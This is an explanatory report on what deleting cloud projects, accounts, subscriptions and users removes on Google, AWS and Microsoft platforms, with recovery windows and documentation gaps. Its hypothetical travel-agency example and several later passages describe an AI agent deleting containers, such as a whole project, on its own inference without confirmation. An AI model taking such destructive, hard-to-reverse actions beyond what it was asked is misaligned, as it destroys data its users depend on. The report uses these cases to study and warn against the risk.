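# What one administrative deletion removes: projects, accounts, users and repositories on cloud and SaaS platforms, and what an AI agent can know in advance

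## What happens when an agent deletes something that contains other things?

Cloud platforms rent out computing power and storage over the internet, and software-as-a-service (SaaS) products such as Google Workspace or Salesforce rent out finished applications. In both, a customer's data usually belongs to some other object. A database sits inside a project, a mailbox belongs to a user account, and an order history is attached to a customer's record. An object that holds or owns others is a container, and anything whose survival depends on it is a contained resource. Containers make administration simpler because one action can set up or close a whole group of things, but this also means that one deletion can remove far more than the object the administrator selected.

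An AI agent may now do the deleting. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, describes an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own, using tools to pursue particular goals. In administrative work, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling software tools, with little or no human action between steps. Each request it sends to a program or service, such as "delete this project", is a tool call. One common channel for these calls is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets outside software offer tools for a language model to choose from.

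### A small example

In a hypothetical example, a travel agency has a project called autumn-pilot on a cloud platform. The project contains two databases, one for bookings and one for test data, a file store with 4,000 scanned invoices, and three user accounts, for Ana, Ben and Chen. The owner asks an agent to cut the monthly bill. The agent finds that nobody has logged in to autumn-pilot for weeks, concludes that the pilot is over, and deletes the project with one tool call. A second later, the platform returns a success response.

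The platform deletes the resources inside the project, even though neither the request nor the reply lists a database. When one deletion request leads the platform to delete further resources, this is called a cascade. The request's fan-out is all the resources it removes or disables. Here the fan-out includes both databases, the file store with every invoice in it, and the three accounts. It may also include resources those accounts own, because a user account is a container too. If Ben's account owned the weekly export that the agency's accountant relies on, the export stops as well.

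Whether the agency can undo the damage depends on soft deletion, in which the platform first hides or disables a resource and destroys it only later. The recovery window is the time during which someone can still restore the resource. Under Google's *Soft delete*, part of its published design rules for application programming interfaces (APIs, the calls through which other software controls a product), a soft deletion only marks the resource as deleted, and an "undelete" call restores it. Google's stated main reason for the design is recovery from mistakes. The rules give 30 days as an example of a reasonable wait before automatic destruction, and Google Cloud keeps deleted projects for that long. The rules also allow a separate "expunge" call, which destroys a resource immediately and requires its own permission.

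The contents of a container can have a shorter recovery window than the container itself. On the invented platform, the bookings database might stay recoverable for 30 days while the file store is permanently emptied within an hour. The agency could then restore autumn-pilot with its name, users and bookings, but without the invoices.

### What can happen to a contained resource

Deleting a container can have any of five outcomes for a resource inside it. All five occur when an administrator deletes a single employee's Google Workspace account, a process Google explains in *Delete or remove a user from your organization*.

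| Outcome | Meaning | Example when an administrator deletes a Workspace user |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed at once | Nobody can recover the resource, even by restoring the container | Google can immediately purge the user's data in Vault, its archiving and legal-hold tool |
| Destroyed later | The resource is out of reach during the recovery window, then gone | The user's own Drive files last 20 days, and only restoring the user makes them accessible |
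| Handed to another owner | The resource survives under a different account | Assets of a Brand Account (a shared identity, for instance for a YouTube channel) pass to another owner, if there is one |
| Left without an owner | The resource survives, but no account is responsible for it | Google Cloud projects become orphans if the user did not belong to a Cloud organisation |
| Detached but alive | The resource loses its link to the container and carries on | Files that colleagues own inside the user's folders move to those colleagues' own Drives after 20 days |

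An administrator who restores the user on the tenth day therefore recovers the Drive files but not the purged Vault data. Of the five outcomes, losing an owner is probably the easiest to miss, because nothing disappears on the day of the deletion. Google leaves the deleted user's permission entries on the affected cloud resources for up to 30 days, so the first sign of trouble may come weeks later.

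The same kind of deletion can also have different effects depending on the container. On GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories, a fork is a separate repository that starts as a copy of another, often in a different person's account. According to GitHub's *Forks*, deleting a private repository also deletes its private forks, but when a public repository is deleted, an active public fork becomes the new "upstream", the original to which the remaining copies connect. A list of what a container holds can therefore include things that will survive the deletion, and omit things stored elsewhere that will not.

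A platform can also reject the call, changing nothing, if the container is not empty. *Standard methods*, another of Google's API design rules, makes this the default. In its example, a request to delete a publisher must fail while the publisher still has books, unless the caller sets a field called "force" to true, which deletes the books too. Google chose this default because deletion is usually permanent and the lost child resources may be quite difficult to rebuild. An agent can learn from the error that the container has contents, though not necessarily which or how many. The error is a weak barrier, however, because the agent can repeat the request with "force" set to true.

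Google does not apply the rule to cloud projects. Its call for deleting a project has no "force" field and works even when the project is full of resources. Particular contents can still block a deletion. Workspace administrators cannot delete a user who is on litigation hold, a legal order to preserve data, until someone lifts the hold. Google also adds a lien, a lock against deletion, to cloud projects that contain Oracle databases, according to its *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources*.

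### Why the caller sees so little

The call to delete a Workspace user takes one value, the user's email address or ID. Google's *Method: users.delete* specifies that the rest of the request must be empty and that a successful call returns a generic web response. The call to delete a project, described in Google's *Method: projects.delete*, similarly takes one project ID and returns an empty JSON object.

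Google keeps delete calls brief by design. Its rules require the name of one resource, forbid any other required field, and prescribe an empty reply in the ordinary case. For soft deletion, the reply should instead be the resource itself, with the time it was deleted and the time the platform will purge it. An agent that received this reply would know how long it had to reverse a mistaken deletion of the container, but it would learn this only after the deletion and would learn nothing about the contents. Google's project call marks the project for later deletion but still returns an empty object.

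Deleting something in the web console involves confirmation steps that are not part of the API call. To shut down a Google Cloud project in the console, an administrator types the project's ID and confirms the shutdown. Workspace administrators below the highest rank must tick boxes to confirm that they understand the impact of deleting an account.

The cascade itself runs on the vendor's servers, in code that the customer cannot read. Google describes the sequence for Google Cloud in its account of data deletion, where it calls the shutdown of a project a "bulk deletion request" for everything tied to the project's number:

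1. Google Cloud identifies the number and broadcasts a suspension signal to the products that hold resources under it.
2. Each product suspends its own share. Compute Engine, which runs virtual machines, halts the operations tied to that number, and the project's tables in the database service Bigtable enter a recovery period of up to 30 days.
3. When the period ends, Google broadcasts another signal, and the products begin the actual deletion.
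4. Google waits for the products to acknowledge, and repeats the signal where necessary.

The last step of the deletion may come a month after the caller receives an empty reply. In the meantime, the customer can look up the project and see that its state is DELETE_REQUESTED. The sample output in Google's *Delete and restore projects* also includes the project's name, numbers, parent folder and creation date, but it doesn't list the resources that will be deleted.

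In a relational database, by contrast, the designer writes the deletion rules into the schema. For example, deleting a customer can also delete the customer's orders, or the database can reject the deletion while orders exist. Before deleting anything, anyone with permission to read the schema can look up these rules, and anyone who can also read the data can count the rows that would be affected.

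### API references and help pages

When customers cannot inspect the rules that determine what a deletion removes, their main evidence is the vendor's description, which usually appears in both an API reference and a help page. An API reference is written for developers and covers a single call's parameters, required permissions and response. A help page is written for administrators and tends to be on a separate site.

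An API reference and a help page can differ greatly in how much detail they give about the same deletion. Google's API reference describes the users.delete call only as "Deletes a user." Its help page on deleting a user has separate passages on mail, Drive files, calendars, classes, Vault data, cloud projects, licences and failed transfers. Every example in the table of outcomes comes from the help page, and a reader of the API reference could not have guessed most of them.

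For cloud projects, the gap between the API reference and the help page is narrower. The version 1 reference for the delete call explains that the project moves from ACTIVE to DELETE_REQUESTED and that deletion begins "at an unspecified time". It doesn't mention the resources inside the project or the 30-day recovery period. For version 3, Google's *REST Resource: projects* states that an undelete call can generally reverse the request. Only the help page explains that some services destroy their data well before the project's recovery period ends.

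An agent may well have only the information in the API reference, partly because of how developers build tools. In an early version of the MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), a tool definition consists of a name, a description and a schema of the expected parameters. A developer who turns users.delete into a tool can fill in all three from the API reference alone. The description is free text, so a careful developer could add what happens to Drive files and Vault data, but the format doesn't require it.

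Later versions of the standard added optional labels called "tool annotations". Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four yes-or-no hints, including destructiveHint, which marks a tool whose changes may be destructive. The hint applies to the tool as a whole, so it has the same value whether the agent is about to delete an empty test project or the company's main production project. Client software must also treat every hint as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The post's main example of a good use is a file-deleting tool, where the client lists the files to be deleted and asks the user to confirm. This works because the request names every file that will be lost. When the agent deletes a project, the client can show only the project's name unless it looks up the contents separately.

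What an agent can learn before a deletion also depends on what its search tools cover. In February 2026 Google opened a documentation service for AI systems. *Introducing the Developer Knowledge API and MCP Server* (Kuras, 2026) presents it as an alternative to "potentially outdated training data" and fragile web-scraping. An earlier version of Google's list of searchable sites included the developer site, which hosts the users.delete reference, but not the site with the Workspace help pages. An agent relying on the service then could find the three-word description but no account of the consequences. The current list, in Google's *MCP Reference*, includes the Workspace site. However, the search tool still returns only excerpts, and an agent must make another request to get the full page. An agent that stops at an excerpt about the 20-day window for restoring a user could easily miss the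 paragraph on Vault, where that window offers no protection.

An agent without a search tool relies on what its language model learned in training, which may include the help page, but only as it stood at the time. Google scheduled a change for early 2026 under which deleting a user also deletes the secondary calendars the user owns, including group calendars. A model trained on the older text would predict that those calendars survive.

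Before an agent makes the deletion call, it has an identifier, a tool description, any vendor text it can find or remember, and anything its permissions let it look up on the platform. How much can it work out from these about what else the call will delete, and how much of the loss could anyone still reverse?

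## What is lost when a cloud project or account is shut down?

A Google Cloud project can hold everything behind a working website, including virtual machines, databases, stored files, and the credentials that let customers sign in. Google keeps a deleted project for 30 days, but it may destroy some of the contents within a week, and a restored project is not exactly as it was. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure group customers' resources differently and allow different amounts of time to reverse a deletion.

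### What Google Cloud does after the request

Google accepts a delete request only for an active project. Google's guide to deleting and restoring projects sets out what follows:

1. The project becomes unusable at once.
2. Google emails the user who made the request, along with anyone the customer has listed as a technical contact.
3. Google disconnects the project's billing account.
4. For 30 days the project stays in the DELETE_REQUESTED state, and a project owner can restore it.
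5. After 30 days, Google permanently deletes the project and whatever is left in it.

The email might alert someone to a mistake. But an agent often works under its own account, so if the customer has listed no technical contact, the email may go unread.

During the 30 days, the project still appears in lists, but nobody can change it. The delete call returned an empty object in version 1 of the API, but in version 3 it returns an "Operation", a record for tracking a long-running task. Google's reference for the version 3 call is as vague about timing as the one for version 1. Google's undelete reference says that nobody can restore a project once deletion has started. An agent that had read only the version 3 delete reference and the undelete reference would have to assume that the chance to restore the project might end at any moment.

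Each product that Google signals during a shutdown can set its own recovery period within Google's overall deletion timeline. A database and a file store in the same project can therefore have different recovery deadlines, even though a single request suspended both.

The customer can restore the project for only 30 days, even though Google may take longer to destroy the data. Google generally needs about two months to clear deleted data from its active systems, and it commits to removing the data from backups within about 180 days. It can also make data unreadable before overwriting it, by deleting the encryption keys.

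### Contents that go before the project

Cloud Storage, Google's service for storing files, is the most important exception to the 30 days. Google says it may delete these files sooner, for example seven days after a shutdown. Pub/Sub, which passes messages between programs, may also lose data early, but Google doesn't say how early. If the travel agency's autumn-pilot ran on Google Cloud, the scanned invoices might be gone by the tenth day.

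Customers can't rely on the full seven days either. Google has published two different accounts of what happens to a deleted project's buckets under soft delete, a setting that keeps deleted files for a chosen period. According to the earlier version of its Cloud Storage documentation, a bucket with the setting on survived for the soft-delete period or the project's recovery window, whichever was shorter, while a bucket with the setting off might disappear immediately. According to the later version, soft delete can't restore anything in a deleted project. An agent that finds the setting on might conclude that the files would be safe for a while, but only the earlier version supports that conclusion.

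In *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, a post on Google's developer forum, Arine described deleting a project whose backend resources seemed to be out of use. Two weeks later, the team found that the public had been getting many pictures from the project's Cloud Storage through ordinary web links. Arine restored the project and attached a billing account. Some resources returned, but the bucket did not. This is one user's undated report, and it doesn't establish why the bucket was missing, although the timing fits Google's seven-day figure. An agent could easily make the same mistake, because any web page can link to a picture in a bucket, and a search of the project's own settings would not necessarily reveal that anyone relied on it.

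### What comes back after a restore

Restoring a project requires a different permission from deleting one. An agent that has resourcemanager.projects.delete but not resourcemanager.projects.undelete can shut a project down but cannot restore it without someone else's help.

Even a project restored promptly may take days to work fully. Someone has to relink the billing account by hand, and the link may take a few hours to work. Google says it may take up to 36 hours for all services to become fully functional. OAuth clients, the registrations that let an app sign people in through Google or read their Google data, may take one to three days. A shop that depends on Google sign-in could restore its project the same day it was deleted and still have customers locked out two days later.

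Some services also need a manual restart. According to Google Cloud's *Restarting Google Cloud Services*, these include virtual machines, except those with local solid-state disks, which cannot be restarted. Clusters on Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs packaged applications across many machines, can take up to an hour to recover after billing resumes.

In a second forum post, *Persistent disk stuck in "RESTORING" state after undeleting GCP project*, a user reported that a disk still had the status RESTORING several hours after the project came back, which kept a WordPress site offline. Google allows up to 36 hours, so this may have been an ordinary delay. The user had no paid support plan, so they could not open a technical support case to find out.

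Google adds that the chance of recovering a resource depends on the other resources it needs. An application that is restored intact may still be useless if it reads its images or settings from a bucket that Google has already emptied.

If nobody restores the project in time, the customer also loses the project's ID, because Google never allows anyone to reuse the ID of a fully deleted project. A customer who rebuilds the project from backups has to give it a new ID and update whatever referred to the old one. Google recommends that customers who want to keep an ID delete the resources inside the project rather than the project itself. An agent that did this would also have to name each resource in a separate request, which would show it and any human reviewer more clearly what was about to be deleted.

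### Does a shutdown stop the bill?

The owner of autumn-pilot wanted a lower monthly bill. Google's guide says a project may continue to incur charges after it is shut down, until the current billing cycle ends, and advises customers to disable billing manually before the shutdown. The same guide says at the beginning that shutting down a project "stops all billing and resource usage".

The guide does not explain how the two statements fit together. The later charges may be for usage before the shutdown that is billed late, but then it is hard to see what disabling billing first would achieve, since the customer would owe the money anyway.

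Shutting down a Google Cloud project does not stop billing for Oracle databases that customers run in it through Oracle Database@Google Cloud, a joint service. Google's page on these databases, updated in July 2026, confirms that billing continues throughout the 30-day recovery period. Oracle's *Deleting Google Cloud Projects* agrees, and adds that applications cannot reach the databases during that time because Google suspends network access.

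Oracle recommends that customers avoid this charge by deleting the databases before the project, but the databases then cannot be recovered. This is sensible for a customer who is certain that nobody needs the project. If an agent wrongly concluded that nobody did and followed the advice, it would permanently lose data that could otherwise have been recovered for 30 days. Someone also has to remove the lien that protects the project before it can be shut down.

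Google's general advice to disable billing first carries a similar risk. Disabling billing stops every billable service in the project, and Google Cloud may permanently remove some resources while billing is off. Deleting a project that has committed use discounts, which give customers lower prices in return for a long-term commitment to a certain level of spending, can also lead to unexpected charges or the loss of the discount.

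### Firebase and other routes to the same shutdown

A Google Cloud project can also be lost when someone deletes it through Firebase, Google's set of tools for building mobile and web apps, which has its own console and projects. According to Firebase's documentation, creating a Firebase project also creates a Google Cloud project behind the scenes, and deleting the project deletes it in both places. The Firebase and Google Cloud projects share an ID, permissions and billing.

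Henning complained on Firebase's feedback forum, in *Delete Firebase project without deleting GCP project*, that customers could add Firebase to an existing Google Cloud project but could not remove it, which made accidental deletions more likely. The reply confirmed that deleting the Firebase project always deletes the underlying Google Cloud project. If a company had added Firebase to a project that already ran its main database, someone tidying up what looked like an abandoned app would shut down the database as well. Firebase labels such projects "firebase:enabled", so an agent can discover the connection by reading a project's labels.

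Deleting a Firebase project can also affect many apps. One project can have up to 30 registered apps, typically versions of one application for different devices, all sharing the same databases, file storage and sign-in system. By default, the project's ID is part of its public web addresses, such as the one ending in "web.app". Nobody can reuse the ID after full deletion, so the customer cannot recreate those addresses in a new project.

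Google's Firebase help page, *Delete your project*, calls the deletion permanent, but the end of its list of consequences says that project owners can restore the project within 30 days through the Google Cloud console. An agent that stopped reading at "permanent" would wrongly tell its user that the project could not be restored.

A project can be deleted without anyone requesting it. When a person deletes their Google account, Google also deletes any projects outside an organisation that only they owned. If a project outside an organisation has several owners, it remains until the last of them leaves. Deleting a company's whole Google Workspace account also removes its Google Cloud organisation, which contains its projects.

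According to Google Cloud's guidance on suspended and orphaned projects, Google immediately marks a project without an owner for deletion unless it meets a condition such as having activity in its logs, a live application on App Engine (a service for running web applications) or a link to a billing account. Idle projects outside any organisation are therefore most at risk. Google also marks a project for deletion once it has been suspended for nine months, for example for breaching Google's terms. In both cases, Google fully deletes the project about 30 days after marking it, but deletes Cloud Storage data much sooner.

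### Closing an AWS account

The closest AWS equivalent to a Google Cloud project is an account, which holds resources and has its own charges. A large customer may group hundreds of accounts into an organisation, in which one management account controls the others, called member accounts.

How to close an account depends on its place in this structure. For a standalone account, someone must sign in to the web console as the root user, the identity with full control of the account, and type the account's ID. AWS offers no API call for this. A member account is much easier to close because it can be done through the API. According to AWS's *CloseAccount*, the request needs only a 12-digit account ID, and the reply is an empty success message, which may arrive before AWS has finished closing the account. If the account is linked to one in AWS GovCloud (US), Amazon's separate cloud for US government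 work, the call closes both.

AWS's API reference for closing an account covers what happens to the account's contents, unlike Google's reference for deleting a project. AWS deletes the remaining resources after 90 days, and until then nobody can use them without reopening the account. An agent that had read only the AWS reference would know the main deadline but miss several conditions and exceptions in AWS's guide to closing accounts.

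To reopen a closed account, the customer has to ask AWS Support, and AWS must receive any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure. In AWS's example, a customer who closes an account on 15 January receives the bill for that month's usage at the beginning of February. The customer then has until about 14 February to pay. If the customer waits until March, AWS may refuse to reopen the account, even though the 90-day period for reopening runs until mid-April. For a member account, the request must also come from the organisation's management account.

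A customer who closes an AWS account can lose domain names before losing the account itself. AWS sends daily warnings for up to five days and then suspends any domains the customer registered through it. It deletes those under its own registrar, the company that formally handles the registration, after another 30 days, and releases those under another registrar, Gandi, when the account closes permanently. A customer who reopens the account on day 60 may therefore find that a domain has been deleted, although AWS can sometimes restore it.

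Some services and charges also continue after a customer closes an AWS account. Trails set up in CloudTrail, AWS's service for recording activity, can keep delivering records unless the customer deletes them before closing the account. AWS does not automatically cancel subscriptions to other companies' software on its marketplace. It also continues to send invoices for Reserved Instances and Savings Plans, which are advance commitments to use its services, until they expire. Closing an account may therefore save less than its usual monthly bill.

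AWS limits how many member accounts a customer can close in any 30 days, but its documentation gives two different limits. The guide gives 10% of the organisation's accounts, with a minimum of 10. The API reference gives 20% or 250 accounts, whichever is higher. Both set a maximum of 1,000. Under the API reference's limit, an agent working through a mistaken list could close 250 accounts before being blocked.

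AWS now also offers some customers a container called a project. Closing a project follows mostly the same rules as closing an account, including the 90 days, but the customer has 60 days to pay the outstanding balance. An agent that knows only the account rules could easily apply the wrong payment deadline.

### Azure resource groups and subscriptions

Azure customers sort their resources into resource groups within a subscription, through which Azure bills them. Deleting a resource group takes effect immediately and has no recovery window. Cancelling the subscription affects every group in it, but can normally be reversed for weeks. An agent therefore can't assume that deleting a smaller container is easier to reverse.

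The API call for deleting an Azure resource group requires the group's name and the subscription ID. According to Microsoft's reference, the call deletes all the resources in the group, along with its template deployments and stored operations. Template deployments are records of resources that the customer created from a prepared file, so losing them may make the group harder to rebuild.

According to Microsoft's *Azure Resource Manager resource group and resource deletion*, when a resource group is deleted, Azure Resource Manager, the service that creates and deletes Azure resources, first deletes resources nested inside others, then resources that manage others, and then everything else. It sends a separate delete request for each resource, retries after some kinds of failure for 15 minutes by default, and then checks that the resource no longer exists. The deletion can fail if something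 outside the group depends on a resource inside it, for example when a virtual machine elsewhere uses the group's network. Because the service deletes resources in sequence, a deletion that fails partway has presumably already destroyed some of them.

The caller needs only one permission, the right to delete resource groups. That right overrides any exclusions in the caller's role that would otherwise stop it from deleting particular kinds of resource. For example, an agent whose role excludes deleting databases can still destroy every database in a group if the role lets it delete resource groups.

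Microsoft calls the deletion of a resource group irreversible. Some types of resource may still be recoverable because they have their own soft delete, which the customer may have to set up beforehand. Customers can also ask Microsoft's support engineers to look for deleted resources, with no guarantee of success. Microsoft asks for as much detail as possible, including each resource's ID, type and name. An agent that listed the group's contents before the deletion could supply these details without having to reconstruct them.

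Cancelling an Azure subscription does not delete its data immediately. According to Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*, in the edition for its separate Azure service in China, billing stops immediately, virtual machines shut down, temporary IP addresses are released for others to use, and storage becomes read-only. Microsoft keeps the data at no charge for 30 to 90 days before permanently deleting it, and deletes the subscription itself 90 days after cancellation. A 2024 copy of Microsoft's global edition gives the same periods.

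Customers with pay-as-you-go subscriptions can reactivate them in Azure's web portal. Everyone else has to contact support within 90 days. Microsoft may delete the data from day 30 onwards, so a customer who waits until day 80 might recover an empty subscription. Some customers may have less than 30 days. An older version of Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* gives a range of 1 to 90 days before permanent deletion, depending on the subscription type.

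A customer can also shorten the wait by deleting the subscription manually. The China edition offers this option three days after cancellation, or seven days for subscriptions bought through some sales channels. The customer must first delete all the subscription's resources. An agent that did this as routine cleanup would give up the period in which its user could have changed their mind. As on AWS, some charges can continue after cancellation, because Azure automatically cancels only pay-as-you-go subscriptions to software services and the customer must cancel the rest.

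### Recovery windows compared

The windows below apply to the whole container, and the last column lists the main exceptions for its contents or costs.

| Container | Contents that go with it | Recovery window | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud project, including a Firebase project | All resources in the project and any Firebase apps | 30 days, through a project owner with permission to restore | Cloud Storage may go after 7 days or sooner, and Pub/Sub data also goes early; Oracle databases cost money throughout |
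| AWS account | All content except CloudTrail trails; a linked GovCloud account closes too | 90 days, through AWS Support, if the customer pays any balance within 30 days | Domains may go after about 35 days; marketplace subscriptions and advance commitments continue |
| AWS project (limited release) | All content except CloudTrail trails | 90 days, through AWS Support, if the customer pays any balance within 60 days | Domains follow the same rules as for accounts |
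| Azure resource group | All resources, template deployments and stored operations | None | Some resources have their own soft delete, and Microsoft support may be able to restore others |
| Azure subscription, after cancellation | Services stop at once; Microsoft deletes the data later | Usually up to 90 days, through the portal or Microsoft support | Data may go from day 30, or earlier for some subscription types; some software subscriptions continue |

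## What happens to mail and files when a Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 user is deleted?

An organisation has 20 days after deleting a Google Workspace user to recover most of what only that person owned. Microsoft 365 sets separate recovery deadlines for the account, the mailbox and the personal files, and the deadline for files is the longest. The two platforms also handle legal holds in nearly opposite ways, so a deletion that destroys a former employee's mail on one platform can preserve it for years on the other.

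### Twenty days on Google Workspace

If an administrator restores the account within 20 days of deletion, Google returns the user's Gmail messages, primary calendar and files in My Drive (the user's personal space in Google's file service), except for files already transferred to a new owner. Files in shared drives stay where they are because the organisation owns them. Groups that the user created also remain, even if they had no other members.

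It is less clear whether restoring a user brings back the other things they owned. Google's help page on deletion lists Sites pages, Data Studio reports, Classroom classes, YouTube videos and Google Play developer apps among the losses, but names only mail, Drive files and the primary calendar as restorable. According to Google's *Restore a recently deleted user*, restored users regain "all their previous services and data". A company that publishes its Android app from an employee's account can't tell from these two pages whether restoring the employee would bring back the app.

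The help page is also inconsistent about secondary calendars, such as a team's holiday calendar. According to one note, from early 2026 they are deleted along with their owner, and nobody can transfer them afterwards. A list further down still includes shared calendars among the things that survive, with a reminder that this will change. The date has passed, so it is safer to assume that the calendars are deleted.

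In Google Workspace, any administrator with the right user-management privilege can delete a user, but only a super administrator, the highest rank, can restore one. Restoring a user also requires an available licence of the type the user had, and the organisation must still have the same domain. A restore usually takes up to 24 hours, and in rare cases up to five days.

Google's *Increasing user undeletion window to 20 days* (2017) announced that administrators would have 20 days to restore a deleted user instead of five, and noted that the change would especially help customers who manage accounts through an API or other automated tools. A script or an agent can remove the wrong accounts without anyone noticing for a week.

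Routine reuse of a deleted user's address or licence can complicate a restore. If an administrator gives the address to a new employee within the 20 days, they must rename or delete the new account before the old user can have the address back. A customer on an annual plan who reassigns the freed licence needs another one to restore the original user.

Deleting a user on an annual Google Workspace plan doesn't reduce the bill. Google advises against deleting users to save on licences and suggests an Archived User licence, which costs less. Archiving blocks the person's access while Google keeps the data. If the licence includes Vault, Vault's rules still apply.

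### What to transfer before the deletion

Anything the organisation wants to keep needs a new owner before the user is deleted. After that, an administrator has to restore the user before transferring the data.

In Google Workspace, any administrator can transfer a departing user's mail, Drive files (including Sites pages), Data Studio reports, classes and group calendars. The user has to transfer Google Play apps and choose a new owner for any Brand Account that has no other owner.

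When a super administrator deletes a user in the web console, Google offers to transfer the user's Drive files, primary calendar data and Data Studio reports. It suspends the account until the transfer finishes, then deletes it. If the transfer fails, Google stops the deletion and leaves the data untouched.

The API call has no equivalent option, so an agent that uses it has to arrange the transfers itself and check that they finished.

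If the administrator doesn't include private files in a transfer, Google may transfer a shared file without the unshared folder that contained it. The new owner then can't browse to the file and has to search for it.

These rules apply to organisations that have verified ownership of their domain. If a business signed up by verifying only an email address, Google converts a removed user's account to a personal one, and the former employee keeps any files that nobody transferred. The business can no longer manage that data. Google does delete the user's secondary calendars.

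### Three deadlines on Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 keeps a user's identity in a directory service called Entra ID, mail in Exchange Online and personal files in OneDrive. Deleting the user affects all three, but their recovery windows differ.

A deleted Microsoft 365 account can be restored for 30 days. After that, permanent deletion starts automatically and nobody can stop it, according to Microsoft's *Restore or remove a recently deleted user*. Customers can't extend this period because Entra ID sets the limit (Cunningham, 2015, since revised), but they can end it early. Microsoft's *Permanently delete an item (directory object)* describes a second API call that permanently deletes a recently deleted user. An agent asked to clear out old accounts could easily make both the original deletion call and this one within a minute.

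The mailbox normally follows the same schedule. Microsoft's *Delete or restore user mailboxes in Exchange Online* also gives a limit of 30 days, and a newer Microsoft page calls this the maximum. If someone permanently deletes the account early, Exchange still keeps the mailbox for 30 days.

Trying to undo the deletion by recreating the user can destroy the mail during those extra days. Some companies keep their own staff directory and copy accounts from it into Entra ID. If such a company creates a new user from the original record, with the same mailbox identifier and an Exchange licence, Microsoft permanently deletes the old mailbox.

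Deleting a mailbox with Exchange's Remove-Mailbox command also deletes the user's account, although the user can be recovered for 30 days. An agent that used this command meaning to delete only someone's mail would also lock that person out of everything else.

OneDrive has the longest recovery window, and the only one an administrator can extend. Microsoft's *OneDrive retention and deletion* gives a default retention period of 30 days, which an administrator can raise to as much as ten years. The OneDrive then spends 93 days in a recycle bin, from which an administrator can restore it with a PowerShell command. With the default setting, the files are recoverable for about 123 days, roughly four times as long as the mail.

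A longer retention setting doesn't guarantee easy access to a deleted user's files. According to Microsoft's *Manage unlicensed OneDrive user accounts*, a deleted user's OneDrive counts as unlicensed, so Microsoft makes it read-only on day 60 and archives it on day 93, even if the customer has chosen to retain it for years. That page was written before a further change in July 2026.

Neither administrators nor users can open an archived OneDrive until someone reactivates it. If the owner's account still exists, assigning it a licence reactivates the OneDrive for free. Otherwise the customer pays $0.60 per gigabyte to reactivate it, then $0.05 per gigabyte each month for every OneDrive that has been unlicensed for more than 93 days. In Microsoft's example, a customer with 100 such OneDrives of one terabyte each pays $614.40 to reactivate one, then $5,120 a month for all 100.

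Under the default setting, Microsoft also archives a OneDrive automatically if an administrator restores it late from the recycle bin, for example on day 100.

Restoring a user also brings back group memberships, which Cunningham says include memberships of teams in Microsoft Teams. If a team's only owner is deleted, the team can remain, but it may have nobody who can admit new people or change its settings until an administrator steps in. Automated flows, small programs that users build in Microsoft's Power Automate, often run through their owner's sign-in, so a flow that sends invoices every Friday may fail after its owner's account is suspended. An agent should look up the groups and flows that a user owns before deleting the account.

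Sources disagree about whether restoring a deleted user also restores their licences. Microsoft's API reference for deleting a user lists licence assignments among what a restore returns, while Cunningham names them as the one exception. Licences are worth checking after any restore, because a mailbox without one has its own deletion deadline.

### Files that colleagues were using

Sharing a file gives colleagues access to it but doesn't change who owns it. On Google Workspace, colleagues lose access to a deleted user's My Drive files on the day of the deletion. They can still search Drive to find files they own that were stored in the user's folders.

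According to Microsoft, after a Microsoft 365 user is deleted, colleagues can still open the user's shared content during the OneDrive retention period, which is 30 days by default. They lose access when the OneDrive moves to the recycle bin.

This delay gives colleagues time to copy what they need, but it can also hide a mistake. If an agent deletes the wrong Google user, someone may complain within hours, while there is still time to restore everything. If it mistakenly deletes a Microsoft user who is on leave, the first complaint about a missing file may come on day 31, when an administrator could still recover the OneDrive but not the account or mailbox.

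By default, Microsoft gives the deleted user's manager access to the user's OneDrive and emails the manager at the start of the retention period and again seven days before it ends. When the directory lists no manager, the emails go to a secondary owner, if the customer has named one. If there is neither, nobody gets automatic access or a warning. An agent with access to the directory can check the manager field before deleting the user.

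Organisations can avoid the problem by keeping joint work out of personal storage. On Google Workspace, they can move files to a shared drive, whose members own them collectively. On Microsoft 365, a manager can move a departing employee's files to a SharePoint site, which belongs to a team or department.

### Legal holds and retention rules

A company may have to preserve a former employee's mail for a court case or a regulator. It can place legal holds on particular people, and it can also set retention rules, which usually cover many people and keep their data for a fixed period.

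Before a user with a Google Vault hold can be deleted, an administrator with Vault privileges has to lift the hold, which can take up to 48 hours to take effect. The help page lists only litigation holds as an obstacle, so an ordinary retention rule probably won't stop the deletion. Google stops applying Vault's retention rules to the user's data after the deletion. Data already exported from Vault remains available until the export expires.

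Google doesn't explain why a restored user gets Gmail back but not the data purged from Vault. The purge may mainly affect messages that the user had already deleted and that remained only in Vault. Those messages are often the ones that matter in a legal dispute.

Microsoft lets the user go and keeps the mailbox. Microsoft's *Learn about inactive mailboxes* sets out how this works:

1. An administrator places the mailbox under a hold, or under a retention policy that keeps content.
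2. The administrator confirms that the hold is in force, which may take some time.
3. The administrator deletes the user. The account remains recoverable for 30 days, as usual.
4. After 30 days, Exchange keeps the mail in an "inactive mailbox" until the hold or policy no longer applies.

A mailbox becomes inactive only if it is already on hold when the user is deleted. A policy that only deletes old messages, without first keeping them for any period, gives no protection.

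Even a suitable policy may keep mail for less time than an administrator expects, because Microsoft counts the retention period from the date a message was received or created. Under a seven-year policy, a message that was six years old when the employee left is kept for one more year. If the mailbox has an auto-expanding archive, which adds storage as mail accumulates, nobody can restore the inactive mailbox, so the company has to search for the contents and export them.

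Suppose a company must keep all mail for seven years and has a retention rule to enforce this, and an agent then deletes a former employee's account. On Microsoft 365, each message remains until it is seven years old. On Google Workspace, the rule stops applying immediately, and the mailbox can't be recovered after 20 days.

If the employee is on litigation hold, Google blocks the deletion, but Microsoft carries it out and preserves the mail. An agent used to Microsoft 365 might see Google's error as a formality and ask someone to lift the hold, which is the only thing protecting the data.

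Holds on OneDrive files are less dependable than holds on mail. Microsoft normally keeps a OneDrive that is on hold until someone lifts the hold, although the deleted user's manager still receives emails saying it will be deleted. A new hold doesn't cover content already in the recycle bin, so it has to be placed before the content gets there.

Since July 2026, keeping OneDrive files on hold has also depended on payment. Under Microsoft's *Retention enforcement for unlicensed OneDrive accounts* (2026), an unlicensed OneDrive is at risk of deletion after 12 cumulative months of unpaid storage, even if it is under a legal hold, so the first deletions could come in July 2027. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Delete Unlicensed OneDrive for Business Accounts* (2026) notes that education and government customers are exempt.

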